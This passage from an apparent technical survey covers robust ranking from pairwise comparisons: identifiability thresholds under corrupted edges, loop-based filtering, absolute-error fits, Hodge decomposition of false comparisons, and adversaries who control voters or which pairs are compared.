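A limit per item works on graphs without sparse cuts. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, each pair of items is joined by an edge independently with the same probability $p$. Fang and colleagues call this the most notable random model for sparse comparison graphs. If $p$ is at least a sufficiently large multiple of $(\log n)/n$, then with high probability every cut has close to its expected number of edges.

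Suppose that a group $S$ contains a fraction $x$ of the $n$ items, where $x$ is at most one half. Each item in $S$ has about $np$ edges, of which $(1-x)np$ lead out of the group. To corrupt half of these, the adversary needs a share

$$\frac{1-x}{2}$$

of the item's edges. This is nearly 50% for a single item, 45% for a group containing a tenth of the items and 25% for a group containing half of them. The balanced cut is therefore the easiest to attack under a limit per item. About half of an item's edges cross it, and corrupting half of those is enough.

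Agarwal and colleagues prove that there is a sharp threshold at one quarter of each item's original number of edges. If the adversary can alter, insert and delete edges up to any fixed share below a quarter, the true strengths are identifiable with high probability. With any fixed share above a quarter, the adversary can split the items at random into two equal groups, corrupt slightly more than half of each item's edges to the other group, and break the condition without exceeding the limit at any item.

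Below the threshold, one pass through the data is also enough to check a proposed answer, because only the true strengths agree with more than three quarters of the edges at every item. Requiring a simple majority at each item wouldn't be enough, because false strengths can agree with nearly three quarters. On a general graph, the corresponding check requires agreement with a majority of the edges across every cut, and 50 items have more than 500 trillion cuts.

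The threshold depends on the limit on corrupted edges per item. With 1,000 items and about 100 opponents each, an adversary needs roughly 12,500 of the 50,000 edges to confuse the two halves of a balanced cut, but only about 50 edges to misplace one item. The smaller attack corrupts half of that item's edges, so the limit rules it out, but a seller who wants to promote one product has no reason to stay within the limit.

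*CURATRON* (2024) claims that its method, a later one for corrupted preference data used to train language models, recovers a good ranking under the Bradley–Terry model with up to $O(n^2)$ corrupted pairs. The constant hidden in $O(n^2)$ matters because, on a complete graph, corrupting about $n^2/8$ pairs, a quarter of the total, can leave the relative position of two halves of the items undetermined.

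### Removing edges from inconsistent loops

Even when the data determine the true strengths, finding them quickly is a separate problem. Agarwal and colleagues first use loops of comparisons to filter out corrupted edges. On an uncorrupted edge, the odds $p_{uv}/p_{vu}$ equal $w_u/w_v$, so the odds around a loop of uncorrupted edges multiply to 1. If the product is anything else, at least one edge in the loop is corrupted. For instance, when the adversary makes item 5 look half as strong as item 4, the product around items 3, 4 and 5 becomes 3.

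*Evaluating Visual Properties via Robust HodgeRank* (2014) had already used the cyclic part of crowdsourced comparisons to detect outliers, with a guarantee for strong outliers on Erdős–Rényi graphs. Agarwal and colleagues instead solve a linear program that gives each edge $e$ a level of suspicion $x_e$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{minimize } \sum_e x_e \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{e\in C} x_e \ge 1, \qquad \sum_{e\ni u} x_e \le \frac{\log(np)}{125\log n}\,\deg(u)$$

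The first constraint applies to every inconsistent loop $C$ of at most $4+\log n/\log(np)$ edges. The second applies to every item $u$ with $\deg(u)$ edges and limits the total suspicion of those edges. The algorithm then deletes every edge whose suspicion is at least $\log(np)/(5\log n)$ and computes scores from the rest with a variant of Rank Centrality.

The second constraint ensures that the algorithm deletes at most one in 25 of an item's edges. Even after these deletions and the adversary's changes, short honest paths still connect every pair of items, because Erdős–Rényi graphs have so many of them. Now suppose that a corrupted edge survived the filter. Together with a short honest path between its two items, it would form an inconsistent loop in which every edge had a suspicion below the cutoff. With $r=\log(np)/\log n$, the total suspicion in the loop would be less than

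$$\frac{r}{5}\left(4+\frac{1}{r}\right)=\frac{4r+1}{5}\le 1$$

which violates the first constraint. The filter must therefore have removed every corrupted edge.

This argument needs short loops because an inconsistent loop shows only that at least one of its edges is false. In a loop of three, at least one edge must have a suspicion of 1/3 or more, but in a loop of 30 the program could give every edge a suspicion of 1/30. The cutoff would have to be so low that the filter might also delete many uncorrupted edges. Denser graphs have shorter loops, so the algorithm can tolerate a larger share of corrupted edges in them.

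The guarantee covers corruption of up to a share $\log(np)/(125\log n)$ of each item's edges. Since $np$ can't exceed $n$, this share is at most 0.8%, while the threshold for identifiability is 25%. With 1,000 items and 100 opponents each, the share is 0.53%, or about half an edge per item, so the guarantee doesn't cover even one corrupted edge. Datar and colleagues say the algorithm tolerates 25% corruption on dense graphs, but that figure is the identifiability threshold.

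With a finite number of votes, $L$, on each edge, even loops of uncorrupted edges are slightly inconsistent, so the algorithm must tolerate some inconsistency. For a fixed spread of strengths, the error in the recovered strengths is then at most of order $\sqrt{(\log n)/L}$, which matches the best known rate without an adversary. The constants are again very conservative. For the same 1,000 items, with the strongest at most twice as strong as the weakest, each edge needs about three million votes before the proof guarantees that the algorithm removes edges whose win rates are wrong by more than ten percentage points.

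### Minimizing absolute errors instead

Agarwal and colleagues left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could recover the strengths on every graph that satisfies the cut-majority condition. For exact win rates, there is a simple one, which fits the log-odds $y_{ij}$ by minimizing absolute errors instead of squared ones:

$$\min_s \sum_{\{i,j\}} |s_i-s_j-y_{ij}|$$

In *Statistical Ranking Using the ℓ1-Norm on Graphs*, Osting, Darbon and Osher proposed ranking items by minimizing the total absolute error, showed that the problem is a linear program, and gave a fast method based on graph cuts. In one of their examples, two loops share an edge, and each of the five edges gives a lead of 1. Least squares leaves an error of 1.5 on the shared edge and 0.75 on each of the others. The absolute-error fit puts an error of 3 on the shared edge and fits the other four exactly. They suggest that this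 fit could help identify the edges whose removal would make the data consistent.

To see the connection with cuts, start from the true scores and shift each item $i$ by an amount $\psi_i$. On an honest edge, the error rises from zero to $|\psi_i-\psi_j|$. On a corrupted edge, it falls by at most $|\psi_i-\psi_j|$. Now move a threshold $t$ from the smallest shift to the largest. At each point it separates the items with larger shifts from those with smaller ones, and $|\psi_i-\psi_j|$ is the length of the interval over which it separates $i$ from $j$. The total error therefore increases by at least

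$$\int \big(\text{honest edges across the cut at } t - \text{corrupted edges across it}\big)\,dt$$

If honest edges have a majority across every cut, this integral is positive for any shift that changes the scores relative to one another. The true scores are then the only minimum. (A corrupted win rate of 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, but any large finite value can replace it without affecting the argument.)

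With finitely many votes, the difference between the largest and smallest error in the fitted scores is at most twice the sum of the absolute errors on the honest edges. This bound is crude, but it goes to zero as votes accumulate. If the fit weights each edge by its number of votes, the same argument applies, but the honest edges across each cut must have more votes in total than the corrupted ones. *Message Passing Least Squares Framework and its Application to Rotation Synchronization* (2020) also describes a 2017 recovery guarantee for absolute-error fitting of real-valued differences, under conditions on the graph and its Laplacian.

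The five-item example shows how much the choice of method can matter. Suppose the adversary changes only the 1–3 win rate, from 1/3 to 7/11, which shifts the log-odds on that edge by 1.25. Honest edges still have a majority across every cut, so the absolute-error fit recovers the true scores exactly. In the least-squares fit, the edge has a leverage of 4/7, so the fitted difference between items 1 and 3 shifts by 0.72. The fit then rates the two items almost equal, although item 3 is twice as strong.

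### Experiments, and two datasets that one edge could break

Agarwal and colleagues tested their filter on simulated graphs of 50 items, each compared with about eight others. They split the items at random into two groups of 25, invented false strengths that gave one group only 2% of the total, and corrupted some of the edges between the groups to match those strengths. They varied the corrupted share from 5% to 25% of an item's edges and averaged the errors over 50 trials. The baselines were maximum likelihood and the Rank Centrality variant that the filter uses for its final scores.

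The error of the two standard methods rose steadily with the corruption rate. The filter's error stayed flat until the rate was high enough for some corrupted edges to pass the filter. The pattern was similar whether each edge had an exact win rate or one estimated from about 1,600 simulated votes. For these graphs, the proof covers a corruption rate of only 0.4%, so the filter worked far beyond its guarantee. It also did much better than the standard methods in a second set of tests, where the adversary added random edges with consistent false results but left the existing edges unchanged. Neither standard method is designed to resist corruption, so the results don't show whether filtering loops works better than minimizing absolute errors.

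Two real datasets from earlier ranking research, GIF and YouTube, were unsuitable for testing the method because they contain cuts of at most two edges, where corrupting a single edge breaks the majority condition. On these graphs, one corrupted edge could make the true strengths unrecoverable by any ranking method, even if the win rates on all the honest edges were exact.

They used two datasets of complete rankings instead, Sushi with 16 items and Irish with 12. A complete ranking gives a result for every pair. They sampled 30% of these pairs at random and then inserted false edges. The filter again produced much smaller errors than the standard methods. These tests are small, though. Items averaged about four or five opponents in the Sushi graphs and three or four in the Irish ones, so a corruption rate of 25% means about one false edge per item. They also had to create the well-connected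 graphs themselves, so we can learn little from these tests about how often real datasets have this structure.

### When the corruption comes with voters

Malicious voters may spread their votes over many pairs. If 10% of voters are malicious and each edge has 100 votes from randomly chosen voters, only about 0.003% of edges have no malicious votes. Almost every edge then counts as corrupted under the cut-majority theorem, but honest votes still far outnumber malicious ones on nearly all of them.

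A link with more votes is harder to corrupt. Suppose 30% of voters are malicious and a single link connects two clusters. If that link has four votes, there is a 35% chance that malicious voters cast at least half of them. With 100 votes, the chance is below one in 10,000.

Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016), in *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*, studied malicious voters with a known pattern of behaviour. A share $\eta$ of the votes comes from faithful voters, and the rest come from voters who reverse the odds. If a faithful voter prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p$, the overall win rate is

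$$q=\eta p+(1-\eta)(1-p)$$

This pulls every win rate towards one half but doesn't reverse the order of any pair when $\eta$ is above one half. An analyst who knows $\eta$ can recover the honest probability as $(q-1+\eta)/(2\eta-1)$ and use the corrected rates in a standard ranking method.

Finding the correct set of $K$ best items on an Erdős–Rényi graph takes more votes when some are adversarial. The number of votes must grow in proportion to $1/(2\eta-1)^2$, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Compared with using only faithful votes, about 1.6 times as many are needed when 10% are adversarial, 6 times as many at 30% and 100 times as many at 45%. If $\eta$ is unknown, Suh and colleagues first estimate it from the data. Their bound then grows in proportion to $1/(2\eta-1)^4$, and they don't know whether the extra votes are necessary.

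Datar and colleagues make no assumption about how malicious voters behave. They can collude, and they know the true strengths, the comparison graph, the ranking algorithm and all the honest votes. However, the analyst decides in advance which voters will judge which pairs, so malicious voters can't concentrate on a weak link unless they are assigned to it.

Even a simple strategy can prevent Rank Centrality from recovering the true strengths. If all malicious voters always choose the weaker item, then for some true strengths the relative error stays above a fixed multiple of the share of malicious voters, however many votes accumulate. The multiple in the proof is below 0.004 when the strongest items are twice as strong as the weakest, so the theorem shows that the error persists but not that it is large.

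In simulations with 200 items and 100 votes per edge, this strategy brought the correlation between Rank Centrality's ranking and the true one close to zero at a malicious share of about 30%. This happens because, when 30% of votes always go to the weaker item in a pair, the better one wins a majority only if honest voters choose it more than five times in seven. Pairs closer than that appear reversed, unlike in the model of Suh and colleagues, where adversarial voters only reverse the odds.

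No algorithm can reliably solve the problem for all true strengths once half of the voters are malicious. The honest half could vote according to one set of strengths and the malicious half according to another, and the data would look the same if the two halves swapped roles. This is the argument behind the cut-majority theorem, applied to voters instead of edges, and it holds even if the voters compare every pair.

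Datar and colleagues prove that their method, Byzantine Spectral Ranking, works for any fixed share of malicious voters below one half. For each item, a random set of voters compares that item with all its opponents. The method then removes groups of voters whose answers differ too much from the median and runs Rank Centrality on the remaining votes. It needs more votes per edge as the malicious share approaches one half. In the proof, when 10% of voters are malicious, the required number is 28 times the largest number of opponents any item has. When 40% are malicious, it is 450 times.

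The method tries every way of assigning a plus or minus sign to the item's opponents, and adds up each voter's answers with those signs. A voter's total number of votes for the item wouldn't always reveal malicious voting, because malicious voters might favour the item against half of its opponents and vote against it in the other comparisons, which would leave the total unchanged. An item with $d$ opponents has $2^d$ sign patterns, so a full search would have been impossible in the simulations, where each item had about 105 opponents.

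A faster version divides the opponents into small sets of about $\log_2 n$ and searches each set separately. In the simulated graphs, each item has about 14 sets with at most 256 patterns each. The running time grows only like $n^2$, and the method still works in theory for any share below one half. Its cutoffs for removing voters have no effect with fewer than about $10^{21}$ items, so Datar and colleagues ran the simulations with lower cutoffs, which the proof doesn't cover. With these, the method's error was about half that of Rank Centrality when the malicious voters all followed one random ranking, the most effective of the four strategies against it. On votes derived from 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the original method usually had a smaller error than Rank Centrality, but the order of the items improved only slightly because several kinds had similar strengths.

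A sparse graph makes the full search over patterns feasible, but it also makes it easier for an adversary to render the true scores unrecoverable. If an item has 10 opponents, the search covers 1,024 patterns, and an adversary who can alter whole edges needs to change five of them to make the item's score unrecoverable. With 20 opponents, the adversary needs to change ten edges, but the search covers more than a million patterns. The running-time bound for the loop filter of Agarwal and colleagues also grows with the sixth power of the average number of opponents. The absolute-error fit avoids most of this extra computation because its linear program grows only in proportion to the number of items and edges, but it cannot use the fact that many false votes come from the same person.

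## Loops of comparisons and the Hodge decomposition: which false comparisons leave a trace

The loop filter and the absolute-error fit both depend on false results conflicting with honest ones, but some false results don't conflict with any others. The Hodge decomposition, which gave HodgeRank its name, shows how much of a false result appears as a contradiction and how much changes the scores.

### Gradients and circulations

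Jiang and colleagues treat the leads between items as a flow on the comparison graph. The flow from $i$ to $j$ is $y_{ij}$, the lead of $i$ over $j$, so $y_{ji}=-y_{ij}$. If the leads come from a set of scores, so that $y_{ij}=s_i-s_j$ on every edge, the flow is a gradient. The leads around any loop then add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once.

Least squares finds the gradient closest to the data. Write $r_{ij}=y_{ij}-(s_i-s_j)$ for the residual. Setting the derivatives to zero gives, for every item $i$,

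$$\sum_j m_{ij}\,r_{ij}=0$$

As much flow therefore enters each item as leaves it, and the residual can only run around loops. Such a flow is a circulation. It is orthogonal to the gradient of any scores $t$, since

$$\sum_{\{i,j\}} m_{ij}\,r_{ij}\,(t_i-t_j)=\sum_i t_i\sum_j m_{ij}\,r_{ij}=0$$

so the squared size of the data, $\sum m_{ij}y_{ij}^2$, is the squared size of the gradient part plus that of the circulation. A circulation has no effect on the least-squares scores, because these depend only on each item's weighted total of leads and a circulation adds zero to every total.

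The circulation splits further into a curl part and a harmonic part. The curl of a triangle is the sum of the leads around it, $y_{ij}+y_{jk}+y_{ki}$. The curl part of the circulation can be built by adding up flows around triangles. The rest is the harmonic part, which sums to zero around every triangle but not around some longer loop. When judges have compared every pair, there is no harmonic part, so checking the triangles is enough to find any circulation. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with exchange rates between seven currencies, using the logarithm of each rate as the lead. No triangle of trades made a profit, so no longer loop could either.

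### Three small graphs

Suppose that A, B and C are equally good, and an adversary reports a lead of 3 for A over B. The leads around the triangle sum to 3, and the fit leaves a residual of 1 on each edge. The fitted scores put A 2 ahead of B and 1 ahead of C, and C 1 ahead of B. The squared size of the false lead, 9, divides into 6 for the gradient (the fitted leads) and 3 for the curl (the residuals). Because the decomposition is linear, adding the same false lead to any other honest data would change the fitted leads and residuals by the same amounts as here.

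In a ring of four equally good items, A, B, C and D, with no diagonals, a false lead of 4 for A over B again leaves a residual of 1 on each edge, and A ends up 3 ahead of B. The squared size of the false lead is 16, of which 12 is in the gradient component. The other 4 is harmonic because the ring contains no triangles.

Adding an honest comparison between A and C, which shows a tie, splits the ring into two triangles. Going around the ring is now the same as going around each triangle once, because the two trips along the diagonal cancel. Triangles therefore account for every circulation, and the harmonic part disappears. The leads sum to 4 around A, B and C, and to zero around A, C and D. The fit leaves a residual of 1.5 on A–B and B–C, 1 on A–C and 0.5 on each of the other two edges, so the curl part has squared size 6 and the gradient part 10. The fit now puts A ahead of B by 2.5 instead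 of 3.

The diagonal also narrows down which edge is false. If only one edge is false, it must be A–B or B–C, since a false result on any other edge would make the triangle A, C, D inconsistent. Nothing in the data distinguishes A–B from B–C, because B is compared only with A and C.

| Graph, with one false edge on the triangle or ring | Gradient share | Curl share | Harmonic share |
|---|---|---|---|
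| Triangle | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Four-item ring | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Ring with one diagonal | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0 |
| Ring with both diagonals | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

On sparse graphs, checking triangles can miss much of the inconsistency. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2014) note in *Robust Statistical Ranking* that an Erdős–Rényi graph needs only about $n\log n$ compared pairs to be connected but about $n^{3/2}$ to rule out a harmonic part. For 1,000 items, ignoring constants, these are about 7,000 and 32,000 of the half million possible pairs. The harmonic part is also hard to trace to its source because it is usually non-zero on almost every edge. Jiang and colleagues suggest adding triangular flows to it until it is non-zero on as few edges as possible, which leaves a short list of conflicting comparisons.

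### The share that reaches the scores

The gradient shares in the table are leverages. If the lead on an edge with $m$ comparisons changes by $d$, the change has squared size $md^2$, and the fitted lead for that pair changes by $hd$, where $h$ is the pair's combined leverage. Because the fit is an orthogonal projection, the squared size of the gradient part equals its inner product with the original change, which is $m\cdot d\cdot hd = hmd^2$. A share $h$ of the squared change therefore goes into the gradient and moves the scores, and the rest goes into the cyclic parts, which don't affect them.

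The leverages add up to $n-1$. If all edges have equal weight, every edge in a tree, a ring or a complete graph has the same leverage, which is $n-1$ divided by the number of edges. A tree has $n-1$ edges, each with a leverage of 1. A ring has $n$ edges, each with a leverage of $1-1/n$, and a complete graph has $n(n-1)/2$ edges, each with a leverage of $2/n$. With ten items, a false edge puts 100% of its squared size into the scores on a tree, 90% on a ring and 20% on a complete graph.

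The cyclic share also determines how easily the false edge can be distinguished from noise in honest votes. If the lead on each edge has a standard error of $\sigma$, a false change of $d$ gives that edge a residual $d\sqrt{1-h}/\sigma$ standard errors from zero. For a pair of equally good items with 100 votes, $\sigma$ is 0.2 in log-odds. A false change of 1 then produces a residual of 4.5 standard errors on a complete graph of ten items, 2.9 on a triangle and 1.6 on a ring of ten. (The complete graph uses 4.5 times as many votes as the ring.) A residual of 1.6 standard errors on one of ten edges is unremarkable, so the false result would probably go unnoticed on the ring, even though the ring is a loop.

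Several votes on the same pair also form loops, of length two. On the ten-item star with ten votes per edge, one flipped vote has a leverage of 0.1, so 90% of its squared size goes into the residual. All of that residual comes from disagreement with the other nine votes on the pair. Honest judges produce the same kind of residual when they split seven to three on a pair, so it is weak evidence of a false vote.

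### Changes that no loop detects

An adversary can change the scores without changing the residual by choosing a shift $\psi_i$ for each item and adding $\psi_i-\psi_j$ to the lead on every edge. This change is a pure gradient, so it moves the scores by exactly $\psi$ and leaves every loop sum unchanged. The single-cut attack from the previous section is the special case where $\psi$ is constant on each side of a cut, so only the edges crossing the cut change.

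In the triangle, the false A–B result alone put A 2 ahead of B. If the adversary also gives A a false lead of 3 over C, the leads sum to zero around the loop again, so the contradiction disappears. But the damage increases, because A's lead over B rises to 3.

Of all the changes that produce a given shift in the scores, the pure gradient, which creates no contradictions, has the smallest squared size, because any circulation adds size without moving a score. The false lead of 3 had a squared size of 9, but the adversary could have produced the same scores with a squared size of 6 by reporting a lead of 2 for A over B, 1 for A over C and 1 for C over B. This takes three false edges instead of one, so an adversary limited by the number of edges rather than the amount of change may prefer the version that leaves a contradiction.

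In the five-item example, changing two of the three crossing edges was enough to make the uncorrupted third edge look false. Shifting two edges equally is the same as shifting all three, which is a pure gradient and leaves no residual, and then shifting the third back by the same amount. The residual is therefore exactly what an isolated error on the third edge would leave. Loops expose isolated false comparisons, but an adversary who coordinates changes to a majority of the edges across a cut can make the correct minority look false.

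Researchers have designed attacks specifically against HodgeRank. *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2022) considers an adversary who modifies comparisons so that a chosen item comes first under HodgeRank or Rank Centrality. In *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the adversary can only insert comparisons while the data are still coming in. Both papers set up the problem on a complete graph, so their theory does not test how much effort an attack takes when the graph has sparse cuts, or what happens when a platform accepts votes only on certain pairs. In the 2022 paper, an attack succeeds if it puts the chosen item first, whether or not it adds to the cyclic residual.

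### Using the residual to find outliers

The absolute-error fit has an exact interpretation in terms of loops. With equal weights, Jiang and colleagues show that the total error it leaves equals the largest value of

$$\sum_{\{i,j\}} x_{ij}\,y_{ij}$$

over all circulations $x$ with $|x_{ij}|\le 1$ on every edge. For the triangle this is 3, the sum around the loop, and the fit can place the whole error on any one of the three edges.

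The crowdsourcing method mentioned in the previous section is the work of Xu and colleagues. They add a correction $\gamma_c$ for every comparison $c$ and minimize

$$\tfrac12\sum_c\big(y_c-(s_i-s_j)-\gamma_c\big)^2+\lambda\sum_c|\gamma_c|$$

The penalty keeps most corrections at exactly zero. The method is equivalent to squaring errors smaller than $\lambda$ and counting larger ones in proportion to their size. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, it becomes the absolute-error fit. Lowering $\lambda$ gradually ranks the comparisons by how suspicious they are, since the most suspicious receive a correction first.

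The problem separates into two steps. The first finds a sparse set of corrections whose cyclic part matches that of the data, and the second fits scores to the corrected data. The first step uses only the cyclic part of the data, so adding a pure gradient to the data doesn't change which comparisons it flags as suspect.

Xu and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, the method finds all the false comparisons and no others with high probability. The first condition is that no combination of changes to the false comparisons is a pure gradient. This condition fails exactly when the false comparisons include every comparison across some cut.

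The second condition limits how closely the residual of an honest comparison can resemble the residuals of false ones. With one comparison per edge, a single false edge on a ring violates it, because all the edges have the same residual. On a complete graph, suppose that $k$ of one item's $n-1$ edges are false. The condition then requires

$$\frac{k}{n-1-k}<1$$

so fewer than half of that item's edges may be false, which is also what the cut-majority condition requires there. If the second condition fails, the method has less than an even chance of avoiding honest comparisons in its list of suspects. Xu and colleagues say the condition is easy to satisfy on large random graphs. That is reasonable for scattered errors, but half of one item's edges are enough to break it even on a complete graph.

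The third condition is that the false changes must be larger than a threshold of at least about $2\sigma\sqrt{\log m}$, where $m$ is the number of comparisons and $\sigma$ is the noise in one comparison. More data doesn't lower this threshold. With 2,000 comparisons it is about $5.5\sigma$. Flipping a vote changes its label by 2, which exceeds that threshold only if the better item normally wins at least 97% of the time. The guarantee therefore suits measured differences with small errors better than ordinary votes.

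In simulations, the method did well under favourable conditions. Xu and colleagues gave 16 items a true order, made every honest comparison follow it, and reversed a random subset of the comparisons. They measured the chance that the method ranked a random false comparison as more suspicious than a random honest one.

| Share reversed | 1,000 comparisons | 5,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
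| 25% | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| 40% | 0.903 | 0.984 |
| 45% | 0.782 | 0.933 |
| 50% | 0.503 | 0.501 |

At 50% the method does no better than guessing, because reversing half of the comparisons at random leaves no information about the order. These tests contain no honest upsets and no coordination. Other work on robust ranking has used similar tests, including *Sync-Rank* (2015), which placed outliers uniformly at random among comparisons of 100 items. Such results provide little evidence about an adversary who chooses a cut.

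The corrected scores are biased, because the penalty also shrinks the corrections for comparisons that are false. Xu and colleagues deal with this by deleting the suspected comparisons and fitting the rest again, or by using a faster iterative algorithm with less bias. They tested the iterative algorithm on an image of 29,322 pixels, using 346,737 measured differences in brightness between nearby pixels, a tenth of them with large errors. Its error was 0.17%, compared with 1.66% for least squares. *Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE* (2017) lists the bias and the amount of computation needed to find the full order of suspicion as the two main drawbacks of the original method.

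### Honest results that look false

An outlier can be a true result. Xu and colleagues ran their method on the 1,230 games of the 2010–11 NBA season, using the point difference as the lead. One of the thirteen most suspicious games was the Bucks' 98–79 win over the much stronger Lakers. The Hawks had lost four of the thirteen heavily, and deleting the suspicious games moved them from 18th to 15th place. In professional tennis, the suspicious matches included Davydenko's win over Nadal. All these results were real, and under the Bradley–Terry model weaker players sometimes win.

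Honest judges can also produce cycles. Suppose three judges rank the items A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, from best to worst. A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. Each lead is 0.69 in log-odds, so the triangle has a curl of 2.08 and the fitted scores are all equal. An adversary who added 2.08 to a single lead in consistent data would produce the same curl. Jiang and colleagues point out that even one person can have cyclic preferences when judging by several criteria. They regard a large cyclic part as a property of the data to study, not simply as noise.

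One of the conflicts in the image comparisons that Xu and colleagues collected arose because people judged by different criteria. Seven people preferred an image with visible blocks in the background to a blurred one, while four preferred the blurred image. After deleting the most suspicious 5% of comparisons, the method ranked the blurred image higher, contrary to the majority vote. The researchers then asked 20 more people under laboratory conditions, and 80% preferred the blurred image. The indirect comparisons seem to have been more informative here than the eleven direct votes, but the people in the original majority need not have been careless or dishonest.

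The choice of scale can also create curl. If A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2 in a perfect Bradley–Terry model, the average win–loss labels are 0.76 for both pairs and 0.96 for A against C. The labels around the triangle sum to 0.56 instead of zero. Log-odds avoid this problem, but they are infinite when a vote is unanimous.

The cyclic part of honest data can be substantial. For six films rated by Netflix customers, Jiang and colleagues report that it made up 30% of the data's squared size when the lead was the difference between the shares of viewers preferring each film. Two other ways of calculating leads gave 77% and 115%. The 115% is impossible because a projection can't be larger than the data it comes from, so the other two figures need some caution. Jiang and colleagues also found two triangles, both containing *Witness* and *October Sky*, with a curl several times the size of the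 ranking's own effect. But the fitted scores of these two films differ by only 0.004, so the curl itself is about 0.05 on a scale where a lead can reach 1. The cycles point to nothing more unusual than a near tie between the two films.

Xu and colleagues published a larger set of judgements, with 32 comparisons of every pair among 16 versions of the same video, and the results are similar. The cyclic part is 16% of the squared size of the average labels, and random error would account for about a fifth of this if the votes were independent. Some of the rest may come from the label scale. Only 7 of the 560 possible triples have majorities that form a cycle, and no two videos in any of these cycles are more than five places apart in the ranking. Every cycle includes at least one majority of 18 to 14 or closer, and two equally good videos would produce a split at least that uneven about 60%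 of the time. This fits Jiang and colleagues' expectation that cycles occur mostly among closely ranked items, where a few false votes could also change the order.

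## An adversary who chooses which pairs are compared

If an adversary only chooses which pairs judges compare, and the judges vote honestly, there are no false results for a filter to find. Such an adversary can still weaken the guarantees for the standard methods, even though every extra vote adds information. Many of the proofs that these methods work apply only when comparisons are spread fairly evenly, and some of the error bounds get worse when honest comparisons are added in the wrong places.

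In the semi-random model, the adversary adds edges to an Erdős–Rényi graph with edge probability $p$. In *Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the adversary sees the random graph before choosing which edges to add. Lee and colleagues study a special case, in which the adversary only sets each pair's edge probability in advance, anywhere from $p$ to 1. To see why this is a special case, suppose each pair is assigned a uniform random number between 0 and 1. The starting graph contains the pairs whose number is below $p$, and the final graph contains those whose number is below the pair's own probability. Since that probability is at least $p$, the final graph always contains the starting graph, so the adversary has only added edges.

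Additions like these gave some reason to worry. Yang and colleagues point out that in matrix completion, methods that work on uniform samples can fail badly when an adversary reveals extra correct entries.

### A star that gains an edge

Removing the A–B comparisons from the four-item example at the start leaves a star, with C compared once with each of A, B and D. The star's normalized spectral gap is 1. With one A–B comparison the gap falls to 0.77, and with ten it falls to 0.49. It approaches 0.42 as more are added.

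The algebraic connectivity stays at 1 throughout because D still has only one comparison, but the estimates for A and B improve. A now has a second route to C, so the resistance between A and C falls from 1 to 0.67 with the first A–B comparison and approaches 0.5 as more are added.

The gap appears in the error bounds because the usual proofs for Rank Centrality bound the error in the scores by the noise in the walk's transition probabilities, divided by roughly the walk's own spectral gap. The walk's gap also depends on the items' strengths, and its size is partly arbitrary. To get transition probabilities, the method divides by a number $d$ that must be at least the largest number of opponents any item has. Doubling $d$ makes the walk half as likely to move at each step, which normally halves the gap. The fraction of time the walk spends at each item in the long run, and therefore the scores,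 stay exactly the same, so a small gap can weaken a bound without affecting the estimates.

### Reweighting the comparisons

Yang and colleagues want to identify the $K$ best items. For this, every item's score must be accurate to within half the difference $\Delta_K$ between the $K$th and the next score, so they bound the entrywise error, which is the largest error in any item's score. With $L$ comparisons on each edge and edge weights of at most 1, their bound for weighted maximum likelihood is of order

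$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{\lambda L}}$$

where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest and $\lambda$ is the algebraic connectivity of the weighted graph. Extra edges never make this expression larger. However, the theorem also requires $L$ to be at least of order $\kappa^4 d_{\max}^4/\lambda^5$, leaving aside logarithms, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest total weight at any item. If an adversary quadruples $d_{\max}$ without raising $\lambda$, each edge needs 256 times as many comparisons before the theorem applies.

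The solution is to give some edges less weight. A semidefinite program, a type of optimization over matrices, is used to choose weights that maximize $\lambda$. No weight may exceed 1, and the weights at any item may total at most $2np$. These limits allow a weight of 1 on the starting graph's edges and 0 on the adversary's additions, which with high probability gives $\lambda\ge np/2$. The maximum $\lambda$ is therefore at least as large, even though the analyst doesn't know which edges the adversary added. A fast approximate solver finds suitable weights in time nearly proportional to the number of edges. It uses only the graph, because the theorem requires weights that don't depend on the comparison results.

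With these weights, the entrywise error is of order $\kappa\sqrt{(\log n)/(npL)}$, provided that $np$ is at least a large multiple of $\log n$ and $npL$ is at least a large multiple of $\kappa^4(\log n)^3$. This is the same rate as on the starting graph alone. For small $\Delta_K$, no method can reduce the number of comparisons needed to identify the top $K$ items by more than a constant factor.

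Reweighting discards honest information. In the four-item graph, giving the A–B comparison a weight of 0 raises the resistance between A and C from 0.67 back to 1. Yang and colleagues left open whether plain maximum likelihood needs the weights, though they found one family of graphs where it doesn't. If items fall into clusters with more comparisons inside them than between them, the plain method achieves the same error rate, and the number of comparisons required per edge grows at most in proportion to the density of the clusters, not to its fourth power. Their main simulation doesn't show how the plain method would perform on a semi-random graph, because it tests the weighted method on that kind of graph and the plain method on a uniform one.

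Lee and colleagues asked the same question about Rank Centrality. They prove that the plain version has a relative entrywise error of order $\sqrt{(\log n)/(npk)}$, with $k$ comparisons per edge, under two conditions. The walk's spectral gap must stay above a fixed constant $\gamma$ with high probability, and no item's comparison probabilities may be too uneven. For each item $i$, with $q_{ij}$ the probability of comparing it with $j$, there must be a constant $s$ such that

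$$n\sum_j q_{ij}^2 \le s\Big(\sum_j q_{ij}\Big)^2$$

With 1,000 items and $p=0.01$, uniform sampling satisfies this condition with $s$ just above 1. If the adversary guarantees that ten of an item's comparisons are made, $s$ has to be about 25.

The constants in the proof are far too large for practical use. The proof requires $np\ge 10{,}240\,(h/\gamma)^2\log n$, where $h$ is an upper limit on the ratio of strengths. If the strongest item can be twice as strong as the weakest, the condition holds only with more than half a million items, even when judges compare every pair.

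For graphs with a small gap, Lee and colleagues use the weights of Yang and colleagues. They prove a bound for the reweighted walk that doesn't assume a large gap, but it has a second term, $\sqrt n/(np)$ times the first. With 10,000 items and 50 opponents each, the second term is twice the first (ignoring constants), and it becomes negligible only on much denser graphs. They say the second term may reflect a limitation of the proof and not of the method.

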